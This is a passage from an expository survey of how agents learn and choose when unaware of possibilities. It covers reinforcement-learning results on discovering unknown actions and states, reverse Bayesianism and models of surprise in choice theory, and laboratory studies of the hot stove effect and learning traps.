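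Finally, exploring must do no lasting harm. The explore action never changes the state, and because only the long-run average counts, any finite loss eventually disappears from it. A learner who discounts the future can't rely on this, which is why the angler could rationally stop. The theorem still holds if some state is a permanent trap, but only because a plan's score is its average from the worst starting state. If a trap gives zero reward, the best achievable score is zero, so an agent who falls into it still counts as near-optimal.

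### A robot that learns to walk

Rong and colleagues tried URMAX on a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors. The robot started at the centre of a round arena with a 5-metre radius, and its reward was the distance it gained towards the edge. Each action was a sequence of four poses lasting about half a second in total. The robot could vary six joints in its legs and ankles, each with two possible positions at the coarser setting and three at the finer one.

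The robot has 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, possible actions, because each action consists of four poses and each pose puts each of six joints in one of three positions. Nearly all of these actions make the robot fall over. Rong and colleagues call an action useful if it moves the robot without a fall, and they treat the robot as unaware of a useful action until the robot has simulated it or someone has programmed it in. The robot explored by testing possible actions at random, so the discovery probability stayed constant.

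In a third condition, a human expert gave hints before the run. The hints included a sequence of movement directions that resembles walking, a ready-made action for standing up, ten suggested positions for each ankle joint, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. Each condition was run once, for 24 hours.

| | Random search, 2 positions | Random search, 3 positions | Expert hints |
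|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 17 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average gain per action | 4.3 cm | 6.8 cm | 8.4 cm |

Across the three runs, the robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling, and in the best of them it moved backwards. When it performed random sequences of actions for 24 hours, it never got further than 34 centimetres before falling. When it instead looked for useful actions and repeated each one, it found a single stable gait, with a speed of about half a centimetre per second. URMAX's best reported speed is 8.4 centimetres per second, about a quarter of the best known for this robot, though a gain of 8.4 centimetres per half-second action would be twice the reported speed.

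The hints appear to have helped a great deal, since the robot found the greatest number of useful actions while searching by far the largest set. This fits a theorem in the same paper that learning time depends on the number of useful actions rather than the number of possible ones if a teacher keeps the discovery probability above some fixed level. But each condition was run only once, so some of the difference could be luck, and the expert changed the ankle positions as well as the search. Rong and colleagues also report that bad hints left the robot worse off than random search.

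The runs show that URMAX can find good actions in a huge set, but they don't test the guarantee that it will miss nothing important. The robot would need about 850 billion random draws to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one particular action among 282 billion. Calling the robot unaware of its useful actions is also questionable, because its designers had given it a procedure that could generate all of them. The runs also took place in a simulator, where falls did no damage.

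### Discovery through an expert's advice

The robot's expert gave all the hints in advance. In *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), the expert instead watches the agent and gives hints while it learns. That paper covers one-off decisions, and *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) covers sequences of decisions.

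The expert knows the whole problem and never lies, but doesn't explain everything at once. It gives advice only if some time has passed since it last did so, the agent's recent losses exceed a set tolerance, and a better action was available. The advice takes the form "in the last step, that action would have been better than this one". If the agent was unaware of the recommended action, it now learns that the action exists.

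Advice can also reveal a missing variable. Suppose a robot that fetches coffee has never thought about rain. One day the expert recommends taking the umbrella instead of setting off. Another day, in what looks to the robot like the same situation, the expert recommends setting off instead. Both pieces of advice are true, so the situations must differ in a way the robot can't represent. The robot asks what was different, and the expert answers that it was raining. The robot asks a similar question when two situations that look identical bring different rewards.

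The expert supplies the missing part of the model, which a surprise like the cobra governor's does not reveal. The agent no longer needs an explore action or an estimate of *D*, and it doesn't even need to suspect beforehand that it has overlooked something.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's long-run average loss falls to or below the expert's tolerance, however little the agent was aware of at the start. For sequences of decisions, they assume that the best plan always reaches an end point and that every variable matters to that plan in at least one situation. They ran simulations in which the agent chose at random 10 per cent of the time.

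| Problem | Size | What the agent had in mind at the start | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee robot | 6 variables, 4 actions | 1 variable, 1 action | 50 runs of 1,000 steps |
| Factory | 14 variables, 14 actions | 1 variable, 4 actions | 20 runs of 10,000 steps |
| One-off decisions | 12, 24 or 36 variables | 1 outcome variable, 1 action variable | 100 runs of 5,000 trials |

With the standard tolerance, the agent converged on the best policy in all of these problems. An agent that threw away what it had learned whenever it discovered something new also converged on the best policy in the coffee and factory problems, but more slowly.

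The expert's tolerance limited what the agent discovered. In the coffee problem, a more tolerant expert never mentioned the umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough without it. Innes and Lascarides found that this omission made little difference to the robot's total reward. In the largest of the one-off problems, however, they found that a tolerant expert never mentioned the last few action variables, and the agent learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy.

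An adviser like this would help the farmer only if the adviser cared about small enough losses. If he speaks up only when a client is losing more than 3 tonnes a year, he will never mention the bees, because that loss is only 2 tonnes. He must also know the best achievable harvest to recognize a loss and, unlike a spray salesman, be willing to mention it.

### States the agent never knew existed

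In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that knows all its actions but not all the states they can lead to. In their example, a spacecraft leaves its home planet and arrives somewhere outside its model. The agent must assign a value to the new state before it has learned anything about it. It starts with the average value of the states it already knows, then revises that value as it learns.

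The agent's *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. Over *T* episodes of fixed length, regret provably grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. This is about as good as the best known results for agents that know all the states from the beginning, at least when episodes aren't too long.

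The proof requires the agent to discover new states quickly, so it assumes that every action in every state has at least some minimum probability of leading to every other state. If there are 10,000 episodes of ten steps each, and the allowed chance of failing to discover a given state within the first 100 episodes is 1 per cent, that minimum is about 0.46 per cent per step. The agent takes 1,000 steps in those 100 episodes, so it will almost certainly reach the state whatever it is trying to do, and it needs no explore action.

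Zhu and colleagues take their result to mean that the agent probably discovers *all* the states in that time, which seems too strong. Their assumption holds when there are 200 equally likely states. The chance of missing a given state is then below 1 per cent, but the chance of missing at least one is more than 70 per cent.

They also assume what they call a homeland condition, that with high probability no undiscovered state is worth more than the average of the known ones. This suits a spacecraft for which most of space is worse than home. It also ensures that the average is a high enough first guess for their optimistic method. But it excludes the farmer's case, because the state he has never seen, a field with its pollinators back, is better than the one he knows.

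## Choice theory: acting on the possibility of the unforeseen

Suppose a neighbour tells the farmer that an unsprayed field can yield 10 tonnes, a possibility he had never considered. He has to decide how likely that yield is and whether it should change his beliefs about the yields he had already considered. An agent who only suspects that she has missed a possibility has a harder decision, because she must choose whether to look for it without knowing what it is.

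### Why Bayes' rule cannot add a possibility

Before the neighbour spoke, the farmer thought an unsprayed field would yield 4 tonnes with probability 0.6 and 3 tonnes with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule only reweights possibilities that already have a probability, so it can't be used to assign one to a yield of 10 tonnes, which had none.

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, quote the statistician Zabell on the apparent hopelessness of fitting such a discovery into existing beliefs, since "there are no old beliefs for the new to cohere with". In their earlier work, Karni and Vierø proposed a rule that at least keeps the old beliefs coherent with one another. Under *reverse Bayesianism*, a discovery leaves the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities unchanged:

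π′(*s*) / π′(*t*) = π(*s*) / π(*t*)

Here *s* and *t* are any two states the agent already considered possible, π gives their probabilities before the discovery, and π′ gives them afterwards. If the farmer gives the 10-tonne yield a probability of 0.2, he splits the remaining 0.8 between the two old yields in the ratio of three to two, giving them 0.48 and 0.32. If he later rules out 10 tonnes, Bayes' rule restores the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, which explains the name.

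Karni and Vierø apply the rule to three kinds of discovery. The table shows how each affects an agent who starts with two options and two possible outcomes, and therefore four conceivable states.

| What the agent discovers | Example | Conceivable states afterwards | Probabilities of the old states |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome | syphilis, for Europeans after Columbus | 9 | shrink in proportion |
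| An option | the nuclear chain reaction | 8 | stay the same, but each state splits in two |
| A link between a known option and a known outcome | light from a moving torch travels no faster than other light | 4 | shrink in proportion |

A new option only adds detail to the old states, so they keep all their probability. But a new outcome or link takes some probability away from them, and the agent has to decide how much.

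### Where the 0.2 comes from

The farmer can't work out the 0.2 from the rule, yet his next decision depends on it. Here is the earlier calculation for a one-year trial, with the yields of 4 and 3 tonnes still weighted three to two.

| Probability he gives to 10 tonnes | Expected loss in the trial year | Expected gain in each later year | Later years needed, after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.27 tonnes | 0.04 tonnes | 107 |
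| 0.05 | 4.08 tonnes | 0.1 tonnes | 41 |
| 0.2 | 3.12 tonnes | 0.4 tonnes | 8 |

A farmer with twenty years left would run the trial at 0.2 but not at 0.05, and both numbers are consistent with reverse Bayesianism.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of a new event. They argue that Bayesian theory doesn't supply a prior either, and that in both cases an observer can infer the missing probabilities from the agent's choices among bets. The comparison is fair, but a reverse Bayesian needs another probability with each discovery, while a Bayesian needs a prior only once and then updates it on evidence alone.

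They derive the rule from assumptions about choice. One is that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks two options that have the same results in all the new states. Another is that it doesn't change her attitude to gambles with known odds and familiar prizes. Experiments testing the second assumption have had conflicting results. According to Karni and Vierø, Ma and Schipper could not reject it, whereas Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov found that people's attitudes to risk changed after being in an environment they only partly knew. Ma and Schipper suspect that those participants were still wondering what else they had missed.

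### Discoveries that bear on old beliefs

Suppose the farmer blames a poor harvest either on the weather, with probability 0.6, or on something he did, with probability 0.4. The only mistake he has in mind is sowing late. He then learns that spray can kill bees, and gives this explanation a probability of 0.2. Under reverse Bayesianism, the probability of the weather falls to 0.48 and that of late sowing falls to 0.32. But "something he did" now includes the spray, so its probability rises to 0.52.

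A defender of the rule can say that it applies to the possibilities the farmer had in mind, weather and late sowing, and not to how he might have phrased them. That works if late sowing was all he meant. If he meant to leave room for mistakes he couldn't name, the weather should stay at 0.6 and the 0.2 should come out of the other 0.4. So we can't apply the rule without knowing which he meant.

A discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 60% chance that crows ate his seedlings and a 40% chance that slugs did. He then hears for the first time of a black beetle that eats slugs. He remembers that the black beetles under his boards disappeared last spring, and realizes that this is, say, three times as likely if slugs ate the seedlings as if crows did. His odds of crows to slugs should fall from 3:2 to 1:2. Under reverse Bayesianism, they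 would stay at 3:2.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani raised objections to the rule in 2021, as did Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. One reply is to separate the discovery from the learning. The farmer first becomes aware that such beetles exist, which leaves his odds unchanged, and then uses Bayes' rule to take account of what they eat and where they went. This saves the original rule but makes it less useful. He had known about the missing beetles for months but hadn't seen why they mattered. If the rule covers only the moment before he connects a new idea with what he remembers, it is little help in predicting what he will believe by the evening.

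Experimental evidence suggests that people follow the rule in some settings and abandon it in others. In *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues found that participants did not systematically deviate from reverse Bayesianism when the new situation kept elements of the old one. The 2025 published version reports that when a change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their model of the old world for a completely different one. This fits the objection, since a change of regime gives people a reason to doubt the old ratios. The first finding does not show that each participant followed the rule, because individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out across a group.

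Another response is to represent beliefs that are too imprecise for a single probability function with a set of them, called a *credal set*. The farmer might say only that the probability of a 10-tonne yield is between 0.02 and 0.4. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) summarizes a model by Grant, Meneghel and Tourky in which beliefs are imprecise just after a discovery and converge over time to a precise distribution. In *Ambiguity and awareness*, Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin find that growing awareness generally shrinks the set of priors an agent considers. In their model, an agent who receives ordinary information updates every prior in the set by Bayes' rule.

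A range of probabilities seems to describe the farmer's position more accurately than 0.2 does. But if he judges by the low end of his range, he will keep spraying and never narrow the range, like the ambiguity-averse farmer.

### Leaving room for something unnamed

In reverse Bayesianism, an agent is certain before each discovery that her list of possibilities is complete. Karni and Vierø later dropped that assumption by adding one more outcome, "none of the above", to the agent's list. It stands for everything she hasn't thought of, which may turn out to be nothing. In this model, awareness of unawareness means giving that outcome a positive probability.

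Suppose the farmer had reserved a probability of 0.1 for a yield he couldn't foresee. After he discovers the 10-tonne yield, he may feel that there is less left to discover, more, or as much as before. The table gives one possible set of new probabilities for each case.

| | Before the discovery | Less left to discover | As much as before | More left to discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tonnes | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
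| 3 tonnes | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 10 tonnes | – | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| None of the above | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The ratio of 4 tonnes to 3 tonnes is the same in every column. In the "less left" column, the new yield's whole probability comes from the reserve, which is one possible source for such a number, but the theory doesn't require it. Karni and Vierø allow all three reactions and give examples of the first and last. Their examples are the exploration of the Earth, where each newly mapped region left fewer to explore, and the discovery of the structure of DNA, which showed biologists how much more they had to learn.

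The agent also needs a utility for the unknown outcome, which reflects whether she fears it or is excited by it. In Karni and Vierø's example, a patient chooses between an established medication and a newly approved one. Suppose success has utility 10 for her and failure 0. She thinks the established medication succeeds with probability 0.6 and has no unforeseen outcomes. She thinks the new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.1 does something she can't describe. If that unknown outcome has utility *u*, the established medication has expected utility 6 and the new one 7 + 0.1*u*. She should take the new one unless *u* is below −10.

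If *u* is −20, she takes the old medication even though she would bet that the new one is more likely to succeed. These two choices would be inconsistent if she considered only success and failure, so together they reveal her awareness of unawareness. Such awareness can also strengthen a habit, because a patient who had never suspected unknown side effects would have tried the new medication.

Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, looks for another sign that an agent suspects there are possibilities she is unaware of. In his example, a man must tell his mother today which phone to buy for him in six months. He can write instructions that cover every combination of prices, but if he suspects there may be a phone he has never heard of, he can't write instructions that cover it. Piermont proves that an agent must be aware of her own unawareness if she would rather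 pay to delay her choice than commit to any plan she can write.

To measure this, an experimenter asks her for her best plan and the payment that would make her commit to it. The experimenter never mentions an option she hasn't named. This avoids the weakness of Schipper's test with the leases, where the wording could make the tenant aware of pollinators.

In another of Piermont's examples, the mother wants to hire her son to write a program. She knows of a better programming language for the job than any he knows, and both would gain if he used it. She doesn't mention it, because hearing of it would make him wonder what else he doesn't know about, and he might then turn down the job to work on his own ideas. So when someone is aware of their own unawareness, other people can have a reason to keep them unaware.

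### Planning over many periods

An agent who expects several rounds of discovery can't make a complete plan, because she would have to say now what she will do after discoveries she can't describe. In Vierø's many-period model, the agent groups together all the outcomes she can't yet describe and estimates how she will value them later. She uses these estimates to make the best plan she can, and expects to follow it.

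After a discovery, she may change her mind, but she will still think the old plan was right given what she was aware of when she made it. Vierø applies the model to an investor whose asset may pay dividends of a kind nobody has seen before. Discoveries change what the investor expects to want in future as well as what she expects to receive, so prices and price expectations are more volatile than they would be without growing awareness.

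### When one unknown looks better than another

In Karni and Vierø's model, the unknown outcome has the same utility whichever option leads to it. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, argues that people expect different surprises from different choices. In one of her examples, someone might expect good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones in warfare.

She also describes two vaccines that have the same scientific description but different names. Someone might think the first could have an unheard-of benefit and the second an unheard-of harm, and so prefer the first to no vaccine but prefer no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" would conclude that this person prefers a vaccine to none and also prefers none to a vaccine.

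Vierø removes the apparent contradiction by letting the utility of the unknown depend on the option and the state. She also gives a test for whether an agent distinguishes between unknowns. If two options have the same known results in every state but one, and both lead to something unknown in that state, an agent who strictly prefers one of them must expect different surprises from them. The test can show that the agent has more than one kind of surprise in mind, but not how many.

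This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. If the patient can assign a different utility to each medication's unknown effects, some set of utilities will fit almost any ranking of the medications that might surprise her. Similarly, a farmer can justify never trying anything by saying he expects only bad surprises.

### The price of a surprise

Halpern and colleagues combine the chance of a surprise and its value in one formula. Their agent knows that her causal models may be incomplete but can't say what is missing. For each action *a*, she estimates the chance ξ(*a*) that it will produce something none of her models can explain. She also guesses a value *v\** for such a surprise, including everything she might do afterwards because of it. The value of the action is then

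ξ(*a*) × *v\** + (1 − ξ(*a*)) × (ordinary value of *a*)

The ordinary value is the same as in the basic model, except that the agent also allows for surprises when she chooses tomorrow. She revises her estimates ξ as she sees more. The printed formula bases this revision on what the true model would produce, which the agent doesn't know. She can still get stuck in a steady state if her observations change neither her beliefs nor those estimates.

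Suppose an agent chooses once between a habit worth 10, which holds no surprises, and an alternative with an ordinary value of 6 and a 10 per cent chance of a surprise worth *v\**. The alternative is better if 0.1*v\** + 0.9 × 6 is more than 10, which requires *v\** to be above 46. If the chance of a surprise is ξ, the threshold is 6 + 4/ξ.

| Chance that the alternative brings a surprise | Value a surprise must exceed |
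|---|---|
| 50% | 14 |
| 10% | 46 |
| 1% | 406 |

If the habit could surprise her too, only the difference between the two chances of surprise would give her a reason to switch. If both chances were 10 per cent, no value of *v\** would make the alternative better. If the habit's chance were 5 per cent and the alternative's were still 10, the threshold for *v\** would rise from 46 to 82.

The requirement that a surprise be worth more than four times the habit is less demanding when the benefits last. Suppose the habit pays 10 every year, the agent's discount factor is 0.9, and she would try the alternative for one year and return to the habit if nothing unexpected happened. The habit is worth 100 in total, and the trial has an ordinary value of 6 + 0.9 × 100, or 96. A surprise must then be worth more than 136, or 13.6 a year compared with the habit's 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the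 threshold falls to 10.36 a year.

A patient agent can therefore have good reason to look for something she can't describe. This is consistent with the earlier result that patience is useless to an agent who is certain, because this agent is no longer certain that her models are complete. But a pessimistic guess about what she might find can keep her from looking. Even if the alternative's ordinary value were 12, she would keep to the habit if she thought a surprise would be worth less than −8.

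Halpern and colleagues observe that surprises become attractive only when the familiar options pay badly. The farmer believes his familiar option pays very well, so by this reasoning surprises would not attract him. The formula also uses the same *v\** for every action, so it can't represent someone who hopes for a good surprise from one vaccine and fears a bad one from the other.

### What evidence could discipline the guess?

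An agent could justify almost any choice by picking a suitable *v\**, so she needs some evidence for its value. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, suggest that she can learn from past surprises. They show that, on the standard logical interpretations of belief and awareness, an agent can't believe that there are propositions she is unaware of. (Piermont avoids this limit by using a richer logic that can express "there is something I am unaware of".) But Grant and Quiggin argue that a boundedly rational agent can still find inductive support for believing that such propositions exist.

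The support comes from differences in awareness over time and between players. The landowner with the meadow has seen both kinds of difference. She once overlooked the possibility that the contractor would take the deposit and leave, and she can see that he has still not thought of selling the hay, so she has no reason to think her own list of possibilities is now complete.

Suppose the farmer has tried 20 unfamiliar things and two of them surprised him. He might estimate the chance of another surprise at 10 per cent, as in the one-choice example. To estimate its value, he could average the values of the two he has had. If one was worth 50 and the other −30, the average is 10, below the 46 he needs. If the second had been worth 60, the average would be 55, and he would try the alternative. A short record gives some idea of how often surprises happen but a very unreliable estimate of what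 they are worth.

The record is also a biased sample. It includes only the things he was willing to try and the effects he noticed, so he may have recorded a trial as uneventful when it had poisoned a neighbour's well.

People may not make this inference without prompting. In an earlier discussion paper, Becker and colleagues reported two pre-registered experiments in which participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen it.

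In *Data, Cases and States*, a preliminary draft by Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2024), the agent builds her description of the problem from past cases instead of starting with a given list of states. Each case records an action, the circumstances and the outcome. She adds a placeholder for circumstances that nobody has recorded yet and gives it a weight γ, her degree of unawareness. The remaining weight, 1 − γ, is her confidence in the data.

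The cases also limit what she expects from the unrecorded circumstances. One natural choice, according to Eichberger and Guerdjikova, is to consider every distribution of outcomes the action has produced so far and weigh the best against the worst according to how optimistic she is. Suppose the farmer collects his neighbours' records and finds that unsprayed fields averaged 7 tonnes, with a low of 4 and a high of 10. If γ is 0.2 and he puts three quarters of the weight on the best outcome, leaving his field unsprayed is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8.5, or 7.3 tonnes.

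This limits wishful thinking, since even the most optimistic farmer can't value the unforeseen at more than 10 tonnes. The same limit also excludes any outcome without a precedent. γ and the degree of optimism remain subjective, although new data may change them. The list of actions also comes from the cases, so a farmer with only his own records would find just one action, spraying.

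## Laboratory experiments: people who learn only from what they choose

If the theory is right, people should correct mistakes about options they overrate more often than mistakes about options they underrate. Psychologists and economists have tested this by having people choose repeatedly and controlling what they see after each choice.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call a similar pattern in people and organizations the *hot stove effect*. A bad first experience ends the sampling that might have corrected the impression it left.

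Suppose a new café's coffee is one point better than a customer's usual coffee on half of all days and one point worse on the other half, so the true average difference is zero. She judges the café by the average of the cups she has had there, and how many more she buys depends on how good the first one was.

| Cups after the first | Average estimate if the first was good | Average estimate if the first was bad | Average over all customers |
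|---|---|---|---|
| Nine more in either case | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Nine more if good, one more if bad | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Nine more if good, none if bad | 0.1 | −1 | −0.45 |

Every cup is a fair sample of the café's coffee, but customers in the last two rows underrate it on average because the unlucky ones stop early. The middle row illustrates Denrell's (2020) point in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners who never give up on an option completely still underrate it on average if they sample it less when they think it is worse.

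People who learn only from what they choose will drift towards predictable options, even if they don't mind risk. A café whose coffee never varies, for example, can't lose a customer through one unlucky cup. Denrell and March offer this as another explanation for risk aversion and resistance to change, which people often attribute to a person's character or an organization's culture.

The effect is easy to derive, but Rich and Gureckis (2015) note in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory with a single uncertain option. Experiments show it more clearly when participants have to learn which of many options are good.

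### Good beans that nobody eats

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, ran five experiments with a computer game called BeanFest. The player sees one bean at a time and decides whether to eat it. The beans differ in shape and number of speckles. In the first experiment, a good bean adds 10 units of energy, a bad one removes 10, and every turn uses up 1. The player sees a bean's effect only after eating it.

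The 88 students in this experiment saw each of 36 beans three times. They then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They recognized 77 per cent of the bad beans they had seen but only 61 per cent of the good ones. Guessing would have given 50 per cent.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 208 students, to test whether players recognized bad beans better just because bad outcomes are more memorable. Some players also saw what each bean they refused would have done. If memorability explained the gap, these players should also have recognized the bad beans better, but they did equally well with both kinds. The gap appeared only among players who got no feedback on the beans they refused.

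Players with and without full feedback were about equally accurate overall, as measured by the correlation between their judgments and the beans' true values. But the two groups made different kinds of mistakes, and players without full feedback were more likely to reject a good bean than to accept a bad one.

Eiser and other colleagues had found the same pattern in a simple neural network trained on the same beans. With feedback on every bean, the network made no mistakes. With feedback only on the beans it accepted, it identified nearly all the bad beans but only 70 per cent of the good ones. So the gap doesn't depend on people's fear of losses.

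Fazio and colleagues also varied the payoffs. In the first version, good beans gave 10 points and bad ones took away 2. In the second, good beans gave 2 and bad ones took away 10. A player who cares only about the present turn should accept a bean in the first version if its chance of being good is above one in six, and in the second only if it is above five in six. Players accepted 73 per cent of beans in the first version and 63 per cent in the second, and the gap between bad and good beans was smaller in the first. In the second version, a bean with even odds loses 4 points on average, so players who accepted such beans may well have been exploring, as a patient Bayesian would.

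In another experiment, 75 students read a tip about round beans with few speckles. The tip supposedly came from a successful earlier player and was endorsed by a second player who had followed it. It was true for some students and false for others. Players wrongly told that the beans were good tried them, and by their fourth encounter avoided them as often as players correctly told they were bad. Most players wrongly told that the beans were bad avoided them through all 15 encounters, though a minority tried them. Among players for whom the beans were good, those who had eaten them more often judged them far more accurately at the end.

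When Fazio and colleagues showed players new beans that were equally similar to good and bad ones, players tended to call them bad, even if they had received full feedback throughout the game. People may therefore start out too pessimistic about an untried option. The neural network showed no separate bias of this kind.

### A rule that leaves something out

The farmer underrates an option and also overlooks a factor that matters. Rich and Gureckis study a similar mistake in people who reduce what they see to a simple rule. They call the result a *learning trap*, a false belief that remains stable even with extensive experience. In their study, the belief lasts because it leads people to avoid the experience that would correct it.

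In their 2015 experiment, 101 people recruited online played beekeepers. They met 16 varieties of bee, which differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. Only two of these features determined whether a bee was dangerous, and the pair differed between participants. For example, bees with both spots and six legs might be dangerous and all others friendly. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one lost 10, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

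Suppose a spotted bee with six legs stings a beekeeper, and he decides to avoid all spotted bees. The table shows what he would earn by following this rule if he met each variety once.

| Rule | Friendly hives harvested | Dangerous hives harvested | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest everything | 12 | 4 | −16 cents |
| Avoid spotted bees | 8 | 0 | 16 cents |
| Avoid spotted bees with six legs | 12 | 0 | 24 cents |

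By avoiding spotted bees, he gives up a third of what he could earn, but no bee ever stings him, so he sees nothing wrong with the rule. If he pays no attention to legs, he can't tell the friendly spotted bees from the dangerous ones. Even if he knew that half of the spotted bees were friendly, he would expect to lose 4 cents by harvesting from one at random. Avoiding them is therefore the right choice given how he describes the bees, but his description is the problem because it leaves out their legs.

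Participants made 64 choices with feedback, then more without it. In one condition, as in real life, they received no feedback about hives they avoided. In the other condition, they learned about every hive.

| | Feedback only after harvesting | Feedback every time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the final test | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Choices that fit the closer one-feature rule | 83% | 74% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (truth: 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |
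| Picked out the right two features afterwards | 22.9% | 40.4% |

For 12 of the 16 varieties, or 75 per cent, a beekeeper who follows the correct rule makes the same choice as one who follows a one-feature rule. The 74 per cent in the full-feedback group is therefore no sign of a trap, but the 83 per cent in the other group suggests that many of its participants were using one feature. The evidence in the last two rows is weaker because both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in the points they earned.

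In the first 16 choices, participants without full feedback harvested more often than those with full feedback, which suggests that they valued the information. They then settled on a rule too early, when they had explored enough to avoid being stung but not enough to learn which hives were safe.

To find out what causes the trap, Rich and Gureckis simulated the task with ALCOVE, an existing model of how people learn categories. The trap appeared when the model could learn to concentrate on some features and got feedback only on the bees it approached. It didn't appear in another simulation, where the model got the same amount of feedback on bees chosen at random. The trap was therefore caused by which outcomes the model learned from rather than by how few there were. This also helps explain why the farmer should draw lots to decide when to skip the spray, since the draw doesn't depend on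 the beliefs he needs to test.

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reports a further series of experiments in which people reliably fell into this trap. FORRT's entry on the paper, in an online collection of replications, lists two successful replications by other researchers. In one, by Ostrowski and colleagues in 2023, the difference in the use of one-feature rules was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

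### Attempts to free people from the trap

In 2015, Rich and Gureckis suggested making the varieties more distinctive so that people would be less likely to treat them as the same. But in the 2018 experiments, people fell into the trap despite various interventions that should have helped.

The order of early experiences seems to matter. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, tested this on 456 people with a three-feature version of the bee task. In the misleading order, participants first met bees without spots, some with two legs and some with six, and then dangerous bees with both spots and six legs. Spots therefore looked like the whole explanation. They met the friendly spotted bees only after 18 trials. In the helpful order, they met every friendly kind before the first dangerous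 one. (The features here are again illustrative, since the relevant ones varied.)

After 96 trials, Liu and colleagues tested which rule each participant was using.

| Feedback | Early order | Correct rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after harvesting | random | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Only after harvesting | misleading | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Only after harvesting | helpful | 54% | 29% | 17% |
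| Every time | random | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Every time | misleading | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Every time | helpful | 84% | 4% | 13% |

The misleading order doubled the share of people in the trap when they got no feedback on hives they avoided, but it did little harm when they got full feedback. Compared with a random order, the helpful order raised both the share of people who used the correct rule and the share in the trap. It may have helped people settle on a rule without doing much to ensure that the rule was correct.

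Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) found in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* that fewer people fell into the trap when losses were frequent, even if they had been told how common gains and losses were.

A learner might also escape by watching someone who knows better, as the farmer might by watching a neighbour. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, let trapped learners observe a partner who was using the best rule. This freed a significant number, but most stayed trapped. The main difficulty was working out the partner's rule from their choices. For example, a beekeeper may see someone harvest from a spotted bee without realizing that they chose it for its legs.

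A demonstration of the right rule failed to free most trapped learners, whereas the false tip about beans, which stated a rule in plain words and had a second player's endorsement, kept most players away from good beans. The tip had to be convincing, since a milder version without the endorsement had not worked in an earlier experiment. The two tasks differ in many ways, but people may find it easier to adopt a rule that someone states convincingly than to infer one from behaviour. If so, the neighbour would help the farmer more by explaining about the bees than by letting him look over the fence.

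Liquin and Gopnik's *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (2022) reports three studies using a task of this kind. Preschoolers and children in their first school years explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the environment better. But exploring in this task can lead to losses, so the adults weren't necessarily wrong to stop. Whether the children's extra knowledge justifies the losses depends on how long they can use it.

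### Rare outcomes in small samples

A person who samples an option freely can still miss an important outcome if it is rare. If an outcome has a 5 per cent chance on each draw, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95^20) that it never appears in 20 independent draws. It takes 59 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) studied how this affects choice in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Half of their 100 participants read a description of two gambles that gave all the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample payoffs, at no cost, before making one choice that counted. They typically stopped after about 15 presses, seven or eight per button.

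| Choice | Took the gamble after reading about it | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

People who sampled gave the rare outcome less weight in their choices than people who read about it. Seven draws miss an outcome with a 10 per cent chance 48 per cent of the time, so many of those who sampled had probably never seen it. This made them too cautious when the rare outcome was a gain and too bold when it was a loss.

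These participants stopped sampling too soon. Pessimism about the gamble didn't hold them back, because sampling was free. When every draw counts, as it does for the farmer, one mistake is likely to last longer than the other. Someone who has never seen the rare loss keeps taking the gamble and eventually experiences it, while someone who has never seen the rare gain switches to the certain 3 and may never discover it. But if the rare loss happens to come on the first draw, the person may overestimate its chance and never take the gamble again.

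### Data that one's choices have selected

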